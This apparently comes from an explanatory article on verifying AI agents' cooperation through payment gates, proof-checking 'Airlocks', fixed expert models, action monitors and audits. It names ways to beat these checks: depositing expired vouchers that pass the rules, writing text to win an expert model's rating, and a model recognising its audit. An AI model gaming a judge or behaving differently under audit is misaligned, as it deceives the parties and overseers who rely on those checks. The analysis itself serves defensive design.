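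The rule can also be wrong. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates to match. Similarly, if the terms of the voucher exchange specify how many vouchers each firm deposits but not their expiry dates, B can deposit expired vouchers and still pass every check. The service then exchanges the deposits, leaving A with −1 and B with 5. Attestation and proof can't catch this error, because the gate did what its rule required. Ciliberto and colleagues propose AI agents that would explain a draft contract in ordinary language and search for outcomes that meet its wording but defeat its purpose. They have not yet tested this idea.

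Other moves are too complex to define in code. Cooperation might mean writing an honest report or choosing a hotel that suits a family. The parties to a proof-carrying contract can then appoint an expert, such as a particular model with a fixed prompt, and agree to treat its answer as the truth. The Airlock records the first answer, so a party gains nothing by asking again. But a hotel could write its description to win a high rating from the expert, and the players would again depend on a model whose answers they can't fully predict. This time, though, both sides chose the model, can test it before signing and can run it where neither controls it. If the model's weights are secret, an attestable audit could supply the test results.

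### Choosing what to attest

The right choice depends on how much of the move a program can control. A payment gate or an Airlock can fix the move, while the other options limit the loss or improve a player's estimate of q.

| What cooperation consists of | What to attest | What the player still has to check |
|---|---|---|
| A single digital transfer | A payment gate with paired orders | The exact terms, and who else can move the deposit |
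| Many digital actions within agreed limits | An Airlock that requires a proof for each action | The contract's wording and the models of the tools |
| An act outside any computer's control | A gate that holds a bond | Who reports a breach, and whether the bond is large enough |
| Work whose quality needs judgment | A gate that relies on a fixed expert model and prompt | How the expert responds to misleading material |
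| Good conduct over a long period | A monitor of the agent's actions | The profile's gaps, and the harm possible before detection |
| A free choice by a secret model | An audit of that model on the exact game prompt | Whether the model can recognize the audit |
| A known property of secret code | A certificate from an independent evaluator | The evaluator's competence, and whether the certificate is still valid |
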